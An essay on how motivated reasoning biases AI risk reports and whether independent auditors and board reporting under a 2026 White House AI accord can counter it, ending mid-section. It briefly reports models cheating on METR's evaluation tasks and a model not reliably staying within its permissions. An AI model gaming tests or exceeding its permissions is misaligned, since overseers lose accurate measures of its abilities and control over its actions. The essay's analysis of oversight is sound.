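# Independent auditing and direct board reporting as checks on motivated reasoning in AI risk assessment

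## Who judges the danger of an AI model, and who checks the judgement

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are known as frontier developers. Before releasing a new model, a frontier developer tries to find out what harm the model could do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks on its own. Several developers have published capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will add safeguards or hold a model back. A risk report is a developer's written judgement of how dangerous its models are and whether its safeguards are sufficient.

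The company that builds an AI model usually also judges how dangerous it is. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the developer as both the creator and the primary assessor of its technology. This is sensible in some ways, because the staff who built a model know it best and regulators often lack the technical knowledge to test it themselves. But the company earns money by selling the model, and it can start selling sooner if its risk report is reassuring.

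Other industries have addressed this difficulty with independent auditing and direct board reporting. Independent auditors, who do not depend on the company, check its claims. Under direct board reporting, the people who find a problem report it to the company's directors before executives who would rather not hear it can tone it down.

### The path of a risk report

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and has finished training a model. This example is simplified because procedures differ between companies.

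The work begins with the staff who test the model. They ask it questions about pathogens, have it plan laboratory work and compare its answers with those of human experts. The model may match the experts on written questions but do badly when a simulated experiment goes wrong. The testers must then decide which result is the better guide to real danger. They must also decide how much more testing to do, because a model that fails a task at first can often do it with better tools and more attempts. A reassuring conclusion lets them finish on schedule, while an alarming one means weeks of further tests and an awkward conversation with the colleagues who built the model. The testers may well own shares in the company too.

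Someone then has to write a report that reduces pages of scores and caveats to a sentence such as "the model does not reach the threshold", and that person chooses which caveats to keep. The drafter benefits from a clear text that managers will approve without sending it back. If the product team's managers comment on drafts, they benefit from wording that secures a launch date.

The executives who approve the report have more at stake than anyone below them. The company's revenue and next round of investment may depend on the release, and a rival may be about to launch something similar. Safeguards also drive away customers, because a filter that blocks dangerous questions about biology will block some legitimate ones. Executives with little time tend to read only the summary, which presents the testers' judgement call about how hard to push the model as a settled finding or leaves it out.

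The chief executive or a small group around them then decides whether to release the model. The directors may learn of the decision from a presentation by management. Investors and waiting customers benefit if the model is released. Most of the people a dangerous model might harm have no connection to the company, and nobody involved in the decision is accountable to them.

Some interests do encourage caution. Many people take up safety testing because the dangers worry them, and executives know that a missed danger could ruin the company later. A reputation for caution can also win business. But a launch brings in income at once, while the harm from wrongly judging a model safe comes later, if at all, and falls largely on outsiders. National Law Review similarly describes "enormous financial incentives" to deploy a model quickly even when testing has found unresolved risks.

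### Motivated reasoning, lying and honest error

Motivated reasoning can distort a risk assessment even when nobody lies. It means reaching the conclusion one prefers by searching selectively for evidence and scrutinising it unevenly, usually without knowing it. For example, a tester who gets an alarming score suspects a fault in the test and runs it again, but accepts a reassuring score and moves on. Each step looks like ordinary care, and the rerun may uncover a real fault, but only the unwelcome results get a second check.

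Take the sentence "this model gives a novice no serious help with a biological weapon", and suppose that it is false. A liar writes it while believing the opposite. Someone who has made an honest error believes it because, say, a software fault corrupted the scores, and the fault could as easily have made the model look more dangerous than it is. A motivated reasoner believes it too, but here the mistake leans towards what the company wants. Over a hundred reports, honest errors would fall on both sides of the truth and motivated ones would pile up on one side. From a single report an outsider can rarely tell which of the two has happened. (How the bias gets into a risk assessment, and what psychologists know about it, is the subject of the next section.)

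The distinction matters because the usual legal deterrent, the penalty for fraud, is meant for liars. Fraud generally requires that a person knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Someone who sincerely believes a risk report does not commit fraud by signing it, however convenient the belief. A person who deliberately avoids contrary evidence may come close to recklessness, and other branches of law can punish carelessness. But a heavier penalty for fraud gives a sincere person no reason to behave differently, because that person does not expect it to apply. Someone with a different stake in the answer, or a reader whom the executives do not control, is more likely to catch the bias.

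### Boards, auditors and assessors

A company's board is the group of directors who appoint, supervise and can dismiss its chief executive. Management is the chief executive and the executives under them, who run the company from day to day. Chief executives often sit on the board as well. Directors meet only occasionally, and they rely on management, whom they supervise, for most of what they know about the company. Boards delegate some of their work to committees of directors, such as a safety committee, which oversees safety decisions.

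A board can get its own information from three kinds of checker. Internal audit is a team of employees that checks the company's controls (routines or mechanisms that prevent or reveal problems) and reports to the board instead of to the managers it checks. An external auditor is an outside body that checks a company's claims or controls against stated criteria. An outside assessor is an external organisation that tests models or reviews safety practices, with or without formal criteria.

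Internal auditors, external auditors and outside assessors might use different methods to check the filter that blocks dangerous questions about biology. Internal auditors would check the logs to see whether the filter had run on all the company's traffic and whether anyone had switched it off for an important customer. An external auditor might examine the same logs, but would compare them with a written standard and sign an opinion. An outside assessor would try to get past the filter. The log checks could find no problems even if the assessor gets through in an afternoon, because a filter can run exactly as designed and still be a poor filter. But an assessor who fails to get through still wouldn't know whether the filter had been switched off for a customer.

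### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord that combines all of these roles in one scheme. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes the chips that much of the industry uses. "Super Intelligence" in the accord's title is the administration's new term for artificial intelligence, and an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use it where the law allows. The accord is about a page long, and its core is a list of "four layers of controls and audits".

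The bottom layer consists of internal controls. Each company agrees to monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment, where alignment means how far a model does what its developers intend. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The companies also commit to ensuring that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Business Standard points out that this clause matters more now that developers connect models to software tools and live computer systems.

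The company must "empower" an internal team to ensure that "all of the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and that someone fixes any problems. The team's role resembles internal audit, but the wording does not require the team to be separate from the people who run the controls, and does not specify who can hire or dismiss its members.

The company also agrees to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who checks the same thing as the internal team, whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended. This leaves some doubt about whether the auditor may examine the risk report. A broad reading allows it, because monitoring a model's capabilities is itself one of the controls, and an auditor could ask whether the tests were hard enough to reveal what the model can do. On a narrow reading, the auditor only confirms that the tests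 took place and that the filters ran. A company that had talked itself into believing its model was harmless could easily pass the narrow audit, because it would have few controls to check and all of them would work.

Each company designates an "independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee the scheme and receive reports from the teams operating the controls, the internal auditors and the external auditors. The committee must also ensure that the company remedies any issues they identify. This is the accord's most direct answer to the problem described above, because the findings go to directors and not only to the executives who want to launch. But the clause doesn't stop management from reading a report first and asking for changes, and it doesn't entitle auditors to meet the committee without executives present.

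### What the accord leaves open

According to National Law Review, the accord contains no auditor qualifications, independence standards or testing methods, and no duty to publish the results. It also does not specify what the committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem. The directors could delay the launch, or note the finding and approve it anyway. The companies agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), so they may end up writing the criteria for their own audits.

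The law doesn't compel anyone to comply with the accord either. Trump called it "morally binding", but it imposes no penalties and gives no federal agency the job of supervising it. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* reports that he told reporters the companies "understand that they have to self-police". Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, might still take action against a company that breaks a public promise. That route looks uncertain, because the regulator would have to show that the promise was broken, which is hard to do when the promise is of "robust" controls. Cato itself asks who would decide what "robust" means, and whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action. Such protection would give companies another reason to want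 a favourable audit.

The two commentaries differ over who should choose the auditor. Under the accord, the company chooses, and Cato considers this a strength because it avoids the drawbacks of government licensing. National Law Review accepts that an auditor the company selects and pays can do meaningful work, but thinks the scheme's credibility will depend on what protects the auditor's independence.

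Avani Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, that two developers could both honour the accord with assessments of vastly different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls under review, or agree a scope so narrow that the largest risks fall outside it, and customers might then take the favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. As the article discloses, Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance. Her remedies include minimum qualifications for assessors and, where appropriate, accreditation. These would probably send work to firms like hers, so they deserve a little less weight. Her criticism of the accord does not need the same caution, because anyone can check it against the accord's single page, and National Law Review found the same omissions.

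The commitments now have some deadlines but few definitions. On 3 December 2026 administration officials met the signatory companies, with SpaceX in place of xAI, which it has absorbed. According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date to review compliance. A company can meet all these deadlines even if management picks the auditor a month before the minimum standards are due and before the directors who will receive the auditor's reports have met.

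Whether any of this improves a risk report depends on whether the accord is right to assume that independence changes what assessors find and that a direct line to the board changes what directors hear.

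## How motivated reasoning enters an AI risk assessment

People who want a reassuring answer can reach one only if the evidence allows it. An AI risk assessment leaves a good deal of room for this because assessors make many choices for which no settled rule exists. Psychologists have studied how preferences influence such choices, though mostly with students and on subjects far from AI.

### How far a wish can bend a belief

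In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed several decades of experiments and concluded that people come to believe what they want only if they can build a case for it that might persuade a neutral observer. They search memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they prefer. They don't notice that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind, and because they have done some real reasoning, they feel objective.

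The resulting shifts are often modest. Kunda discusses a 1959 experiment in which Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith gave people a boring task, then induced some of them to tell someone else it was fun and exciting. Those who had praised the task later rated it 1.35 on a scale from −5 to +5, compared with about −0.45 among those who had not. They had convinced themselves that the task was mildly pleasant, but not nearly as enjoyable as they had claimed.

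Kunda's own experiment on caffeine is closer to risk assessment. She gave men and women an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of it found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and the women showed it only when the article described the health risk as serious. Heavy consumers of both sexes presumably started with similar beliefs about caffeine, so prior belief alone can't easily explain why only the women doubted the article.

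In a later study, Kunda and a colleague had people read a detailed account of research linking caffeine to a disease. Readers with a reason to dislike the finding listed fewer strengths in the research and rated its methods as less sound. They could still tell its stronger parts from its weaker ones, so they had evidently read it carefully. Diligence and expertise therefore don't protect an assessor from the bias, and an expert may even be better at finding plausible objections.

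Testers have much more freedom to reach the conclusion they prefer when the evidence is not clear-cut, as when a model scores 48 percent on a test and 50 would trigger new safeguards. A tester who watches a model break into a well-defended network can hardly conclude that it is bad at hacking.

### Choices that no rule settles

The developer first decides which threats to examine. If it tests for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks but not for, say, mass manipulation of voters, there is no score for voter manipulation that anyone has to explain. The developer must also define each threat more narrowly. A model might give a complete novice little help with a pathogen but save a trained microbiologist months of work, and the developer chooses which of them the test represents.

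Many organisations rate each risk by its likelihood and impact. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) describes this scoring as largely intuitive and proposes replacing the overall guess with 64 factors that someone can observe and document, such as how often security incidents have occurred. The paper's list of risks is for organisations outside the AI industry, but the approach would also apply to AI companies. It reduces assessors' discretion but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to choose and weight the factors.

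Setting the capability threshold involves similar choices. A company may promise new safeguards for a model that gives "serious" help to an attacker, but someone has to decide which test results count as serious. For example, novices with the model might complete twice as many steps of a laboratory procedure as novices without it. People can judge more fairly whether that is serious before they see the result. Afterwards, a threshold just above the model's score will seem more reasonable than it otherwise would, at least to people who need the model to stay below it.

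Testers must also decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's abilities. They can give the model better tools, more attempts or clearer instructions, or train it further on the task. A model with a 5 percent chance of completing a task on each independent attempt has about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Allowing 20 attempts is the better test if a real attacker could make that many unnoticed, but allowing one is better if the first failure would set off an alarm. A tester can defend either choice, even though the two tests give opposite impressions of the same model.

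Elicitation has no natural end. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may only show that the testers didn't find the right approach, so they always have to judge whether further effort is worthwhile. Kunda describes an experiment in which participants made a similar decision, choosing how many athletic competitions to watch before predicting the athletes' final ranking. Only those who expected watching to be hard work applied the sound statistical principle that several competitions predict much better than one, which let them conclude that a fairly small number would be enough. Kunda cautions that they may just have thought harder than the others. Even so, a testing team with two weeks left before a launch has much the same incentive to conclude that a small amount of work is enough.

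Someone then has to interpret the results. A model that fails to write a working cyberattack might lack the skill, or it might have refused in a way that the testers mistook for inability. In a 1979 experiment that Kunda reviews, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Each group criticized the methods of the study it disagreed with more harshly, complaining of small samples or missing controls. These are proper scientific objections, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect bias from one participant's comments, but it was apparent when the researchers compared the two groups.

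The choices also build on one another. A team that defines the threat slightly too narrowly, sets the threshold slightly too high and finishes slightly too early may reach a conclusion far from a neutral team's, even if no single decision looks unreasonable. Murphy and Matthews mention a pattern that the sociologist Diane Vaughan found in organisational accidents, in which people gradually accept lower safety standards through a series of small decisions to go ahead.

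### Second looks at unwelcome results

Peter Ditto and David Lopez observed uneven checking directly in 1992, using a sham medical test. According to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, they told participants that the test was for a dangerous enzyme deficiency and had them put saliva on a strip. Some participants believed that a colour change meant good health, and others that it meant illness. The strip never changed colour. People who took this as bad news waited longer before deciding that the test had finished, were more likely to repeat it, and rated it as less accurate.

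In another of their experiments, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him. If they disliked him, they "turned over a few cards, shrugged and called it a day", according to a summary that Decision Science News quotes. They kept looking if they hoped to find something good.

AI testers who recheck only alarming results can clear many more dangerous models, even if nobody lies. Suppose that a test misses a real danger 20 percent of the time, and that the testers rerun every alarming result, up to three runs in all, and clear a model after one reassuring run. Out of 100 dangerous models, the first run wrongly clears 20. The testers rerun the other 80, and the second run clears 16 of them. They rerun the remaining 64, and the third run clears about 13. This makes about 49 dangerous models cleared in total, so the miss rate has risen from 20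 percent to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent.

The habit persists partly because it has a benefit. Suppose the same test also raises a false alarm for 20 percent of harmless models. The table compares three ways of using the test.

| Testing rule | Dangerous models cleared | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Run once and accept the result | 20% | 20% |
| Rerun only alarming results, up to three runs | 49% | 1% |
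| Run three times every time and go with the majority | 10% | 10% |

Rerunning only the alarming results removes nearly all false alarms. Testers who have wasted weeks on false alarms will see this rule working, but they may never hear about a dangerous model they cleared. Running every test three times reduces both false alarms and missed dangers, but it takes time and money to recheck results that everyone was happy with.

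The rule also makes a reassuring verdict weaker evidence that a model is harmless. If the testers run the test once, a harmless model is four times as likely as a dangerous one to get a reassuring verdict (80 percent against 20). If they rerun only the alarming results, it is about twice as likely (99 percent against 49). A director who reads "the model passed" in a summary cannot tell which of these applies, but someone with a record of every run could.

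These figures assume that the runs are independent, but real runs often aren't. If a model passes or fails for the same reason every time, rerunning the test changes little and the miss rate stays closer to 20 percent. Careful testers also look for a specific fault before discarding a result. The calculation illustrates how large the effect could be but doesn't show how often developers test this way.

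### Taking a side before reading the file

The staff of a frontier developer know what their employer would like to hear before they see the first score. An experiment on legal disputes suggests that this order matters. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer gave pairs of people a file on a motorcyclist's $100,000 lawsuit against a car driver over a road accident. Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe the design. Both people in a pair read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case and knew they had the same information. They predicted the judge's award, with a small bonus for a guess within $5,000 of it, and then had 30 minutes to negotiate a settlement. Delay cost both of them money, and if they failed to agree, the judge's actual award of $30,560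 applied.

Half of the pairs learned their sides before reading the file, and the other half learned them only after reading it and making their predictions. Among pairs who knew their sides first, the motorcyclist's prediction exceeded the driver's by about $18,500 on average, and 28 percent failed to settle. Among pairs who learned their sides afterwards, the gap was about $7,000, and 6 percent failed to settle.

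The researchers controlled whether people knew their side before reading the file. This mattered because earlier experiments had shown that people with more biased predictions were less likely to settle, but another trait, such as stubbornness, might have caused both. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. People who read the file before learning their side have already formed an estimate, and they seem to find it harder to distort that estimate later than to read the file in a biased way from the start.

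The bonus for accuracy did not remove the bias in people who knew their side, and apparently a warning doesn't either. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, mention earlier work in which they told participants about the bias. The participants then expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves. This suggests that a company may not be able to solve the problem with a training course.

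Using the same accident case, Babcock and colleagues got much better results with a different instruction, which asked some participants to write down the weaknesses of their own side before negotiating. The two sides' predictions differed by an average of $4,676 in these pairs, compared with $21,783 in pairs without the instruction. Only 4 percent of the instructed pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the others. The experiment had only 49 pairs, all business students. The instruction also told participants that people in disputes are often surprised by the judge's ruling, so some may have guessed what the researchers wanted and adjusted their predictions to match.

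An AI developer could borrow from both designs by having people with no stake in the launch read the test results, or by having the testers write down what would count as dangerous before they run anything. It could also require the drafter of the risk report to list the best reasons to think its conclusion is wrong. It is hard to judge how well these measures would work at a developer, because the participants had held their side for less than an hour and had a few dollars or part of a course grade at stake. An employee may have years of loyalty and a large shareholding, but also more training and a professional reputation to protect.

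### Discretion in real AI assessments

Published AI assessments involve the same kinds of choice, which sometimes have very large effects. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated.

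The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and there is a case for either way of scoring. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do honest work should count a cheated run as a failure, but someone worried about what it could do if it ignored the rules might treat clever cheating as a sign of ability. METR did not pick the convenient number, and it warned that the figures were not robust. But a developer that had the same results and had promised new safeguards at 40 hours could report a figure above or below that threshold and give a reasonable explanation for it.

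Anthropic relied more directly on human judgement in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. (A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model and its test results.) One of Anthropic's thresholds concerned whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff. By Anthropic's count, none of the 16 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software.

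These people are worth asking because they use the model every day and know what a junior researcher does. But they work for the company whose model they are judging, and there were only 16 of them. Even if they were a random sample of the staff, zero out of 16 would be compatible with about one in six of their colleagues disagreeing. Anthropic also followed up with respondents where answers conflicted. This can correct misunderstandings, such as a misread question, but it can also work like the reruns described above. If a company goes back only to people whose answers suggest that the model has crossed the threshold, it will correct false alarms but not false reassurance. Asking everyone the same follow-up questions would avoid this.

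A 2025 dispute concerned the threshold itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which become stricter as models become more dangerous. In the first version, from September 2023, the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections and announced that it had "ruled out" the need for ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force did not publicly define ASL-4, and that the main version history did not explicitly mention the dropped promise.

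Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete acknowledged this, and that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the version history, discussed the change. But it maintained that the original promise was more specific because it included "warning sign evaluations", which the new policy did not set out in detail. Anthropic also denied that it could change the policy whenever it liked. Changes need the approval of the board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable.

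The two accounts are largely compatible, and on either one the revision had a real drawback. If the tests had been written down in advance, everyone would have known which results counted as a warning before Opus 4 produced any. With only a general threshold, the company has more freedom to decide afterwards what its results mean. But the revision came about seven months before the release, which doesn't fit a simple story of a company loosening its rules to get a product out. Anthropic also applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 as a precaution, saying it had not established that the model needed them. A company determined to read every doubt in its own favour would be unlikely to do that.

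OpenAI provides stronger counter-evidence. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. OpenAI was willing to act on bad news from its own tests even with a launch only weeks away. This fits Kunda's view that people accept unwelcome conclusions when they can't find a good enough argument against them. It doesn't show how OpenAI handles weaker warnings, and outsiders can't easily tell when someone has explained away an ambiguous result.

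None of these cases proves a motive. Critics of the early research on motivated reasoning argued that people might reach convenient conclusions because their past experience made those conclusions plausible, and the same argument applies here. Anthropic's staff had seen many earlier models fall short of replacing a researcher, so they had good reason to expect the same of Opus 4.6, whatever they hoped. People who already think the dangers are manageable may also be more willing to join a frontier developer. The GPT-6.1 Astra case has the same weakness in the other direction, because avoiding an expensive accident is also in a company's interest.

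Kunda could separate motive from belief because she compared women and men who had read the same article. An outsider reading one company's risk report has nothing to compare it with. A proper test would give the same model results to assessors with different stakes in the answer, as researchers have done with financial auditors.

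## What makes an auditor independent, and whether independence works

An auditor can be a separate organization and still depend on one client's fees to pay its staff, so independence is a matter of degree. A company can influence its auditor at several points, from the choice of auditor to the publication of the report, and preventing influence at one point does not prevent it at the others.

### How an auditor can depend on its client

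A company that chooses its own auditor can talk to several firms and pick the most accommodating. Firms that want the work will learn that a reputation for leniency wins it, so the company never has to ask for a favourable report.

The company usually pays the auditor too. Even if a regulator chose the auditor, a company that negotiated the fee could push it below the cost of thorough work. Auditors also undercut each other. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, 1997) describes accounting firms that accepted a loss for the first year or two to win a client. Such a firm only makes money if the client stays for several more years, so it has a good reason to avoid an early quarrel.

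An auditor's independence also depends on who can end the contract. If the client can leave at any time, every unwelcome finding puts future fees at risk, whereas an auditor with a guaranteed five-year term can report bad news in the first year without risking the next four years' fees. The guarantee gives less protection in the final year, when the auditor may be hoping for renewal. A ban on renewal would remove that hope, but the auditor would have to leave just when it had learned how the company works.

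Many auditors sell their clients other services, such as tax advice and consulting, which can be far more profitable than the audit. Bazerman and colleagues discuss Phar-Mor, a US discount drugstore chain that went bankrupt in 1992 after overstating its earnings by $985 million over three years. Its auditor, Coopers & Lybrand, missed the fraud, and a jury found the firm liable to a group of investors. The investors argued that the partner in charge was eager for business because the firm had denied him an additional share of profits for selling too few of its services. He had then begun selling services to relatives and associates of Phar-Mor's president. The firm in Desai's example, which reviews controls it helped design, would have a similar conflict.

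A company that sets the scope of an audit can keep the auditor from examining the main danger. It might allow tests of a model's knowledge of biology but not of its hacking skills, or let the auditor examine the released model but not a more capable one that only employees use. The resulting report could be accurate and still omit the main danger. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, usually under contracts that the public never sees.

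A company's control over publication often takes the form of a redaction right, a contractual right to have information removed from an assessor's report before it is published. This right can be justified, since a report on biological weapons could contain instructions that nobody should publish. But a company could also use it to remove an embarrassing paragraph. Readers can better judge whether a removal was justified if the report marks each one and gives the reason.

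Finally, someone has to check the auditor's work by repeating some of the tests. Otherwise, a careless audit, which costs less, looks the same as a careful one.

### When honesty pays

Suppose that an auditor finds a serious problem and can either report it or leave it out. An honest report makes it more likely that the client will go elsewhere. An omission may bring a penalty if someone discovers it. An auditor who cares only about money will report the problem if

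*p* × *L* > *q* × *F*

Here *p* is the chance that someone discovers the omission, and *L* is what the auditor then loses in fines, lawsuits and reputation. An honest report raises the chance of losing the client by *q*, and *F* is the value of the client's future fees.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p* is 2 percent and *L* is $20 million, so an omission has an expected cost of $400,000. If an honest report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, and the client's future fees are worth $5 million, honesty has an expected cost of $1.5 million. The auditor therefore loses less by keeping quiet.

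Several changes could reverse this. Rechecks that raised the chance of discovery to 10 percent would bring the expected penalty to $2 million, more than the cost of honesty. A contract that the client could hardly ever cancel might reduce *q* to 5 percentage points, and honesty would then cost only $250,000. A legislator could instead raise the penalty, but at a 2 percent chance of discovery it would have to exceed $75 million to outweigh the cost of honesty. A small assessor would go bankrupt long before paying that much.

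The condition is hard to meet in AI auditing. There are only a few frontier developers, so each accounts for a large share of an assessor's potential work. Poor audits may also rarely be discovered, because a model can have a dangerous ability for years before anyone misuses it, and after an accident it may be unclear whether a better audit would have prevented it.

Most auditors care about more than money. Professional pride works like an extra penalty for dishonesty, even when nobody else finds out, but it only helps if auditors know they are being dishonest.

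### Auditors who believe their own reports

The calculation above assumes that the auditor sees the problem and then decides whether to report it. Bazerman and colleagues think that bias typically enters earlier, while the auditor is forming a judgement, so the threat of a penalty does little to prevent it, just as fraud law does little against an executive who sincerely believes a false claim. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls a related process "moral seduction" and argues that professionals are often unaware of how much their conflicts of interest have compromised them.

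Bazerman and colleagues argue that several features of auditing strengthen the bias. The auditor knows the people at the client whom an unfavorable report would hurt, but cannot identify the investors who might lose money from a lenient one. An AI assessor may likewise know the engineers whose launch an unfavorable report would delay, but not the people whom a misused model might harm. Bazerman and colleagues also point to ambiguous rules, delayed harm and standards that slip gradually, all of which occur in AI risk assessment too.

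The argument has a gap, because penalties fall on firms as well as individuals. An accounting firm that fears lawsuits can have a second partner review every difficult judgement, even if none of its auditors thinks their own work needs it. The threat of a large penalty could therefore reduce sincere bias indirectly. The word "impossibility" in the article's title also overstates the evidence. That evidence came largely from the motorcycle accident experiments, in which no auditors took part.

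Even so, the argument is a reason to prefer remedies that weaken the auditor's wish for a favourable answer, such as taking away the client's power to dismiss the auditor, because these should work on sincere auditors as well as dishonest ones. Bazerman and Loewenstein returned to the subject in 2002 with Don Moore, and most of the remedies in Martin's summary of their article are of this kind. Accounting firms would give up consulting and tax work. Contracts would run for a fixed period at a fixed fee, and clients could neither end them early nor rehire the firm afterwards. Auditors could not take jobs with their clients for at least five years. The summary also lists teaching auditors about unconscious bias, which looks like the weakest remedy because participants in the accident experiments stayed biased after being warned about it.

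### Experts who know who hired them

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five short accounting cases for which the rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company in question had hired them as its external auditor, and half read that they were working for an outside investor considering buying into it. The auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, and those who imagined working for the investor approved it 21 percent of the time.

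A gap this large would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time if the role made no difference. The auditors also said what they thought the correct figures were, and those working for the company tended to favour the company. The paper reports this second difference as statistically non-significant, with a p-value of 0.081, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about 0.046, so one of the two numbers is probably wrong.

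Half of the auditors worked out their own figures before seeing the company's, and the other half afterwards. The order made no significant difference. This is a little discouraging for AI auditing, where one might hope to protect assessors by having them reach their own conclusion before reading the developer's.

The experiment probably understates the effect of a real client. The auditors had no fees at stake and nobody to face afterwards. They also had good reason to guard against bias, since they had signed a consent form entitled "Auditor independence and bias" and their firm had recently hired them from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. But the cases had no agreed answer, so the experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth, and the auditors working for an investor may have been too strict.

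A second experiment tested whether people believe their own biased reports. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman put 112 members of the public into groups of four. In each group, a buyer and a seller negotiated over a company, and each had an agent to advise them. The agents gave a public opinion of the company's value, then a private one for the researchers only. They could earn an extra $3 if their private figure came within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million. The private opinions were still biased, which suggests that the agents had come to believe what they said in public. However, $3 is a small incentive to change one's mind, and the participants were not professionals.

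Forensic experts have shown a larger effect under more realistic conditions. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous certain sex offenders were, and misled them into thinking they were working for a real prosecution or defence team. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the experts had two days of training, received $400, and all scored the same four offenders from authentic records. Before starting, they met an actor who played the lawyer, made some mildly slanted remarks and hinted at more paid work.

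Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the offenders higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference that large means the average expert on the prosecution side gave a higher score than about 80 percent of those on the defence side. The gap was much larger on the more subjective of the two scoring systems, so an AI assessor who has to judge whether a model's help is "serious" would probably be more prone to this bias than one who counts completed tasks.

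In ordinary court cases, lawyers look for experts who already agree with them, so a difference between the two sides' experts doesn't show that working for a side changed anyone's opinion. Murrie and colleagues ruled out this selection effect by assigning experts to sides themselves. But their study doesn't show how much of the remaining effect came from the lawyer's remarks, the prospect of more work or simply being on a side. A developer that briefs its assessors before they start testing may influence them in all three ways.

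The effect does not always appear. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge the credibility of an accusation of child abuse. Each participant was told they had been hired by the defence, the accuser's side or the court. The three groups' credibility ratings did not differ significantly. However, participants on the defence side emphasised evidence against the accusation more than those on the accuser's side did.

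Half of the participants also used a structured method, a grid for comparing every piece of evidence with every possible explanation. This didn't significantly change their ratings or the evidence they chose. Participants did the experiment online for a voucher worth a few euros, and the researchers had planned for 206 of them, so it could easily have missed a small effect. Still, someone who reads only an assessor's verdict could miss a bias that shows up in the choice of evidence, and a better template may not remove it.

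### Random assignment in Gujarat

These experiments all test how experts behave when they depend on a client. The best evidence on the effect of removing that dependence comes from factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to redesign its environmental audit system.

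Since 1996, plants likely to cause heavy pollution had needed a yearly audit by a private firm of their choice. The regulator already recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off dishonest ones. Each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors often could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

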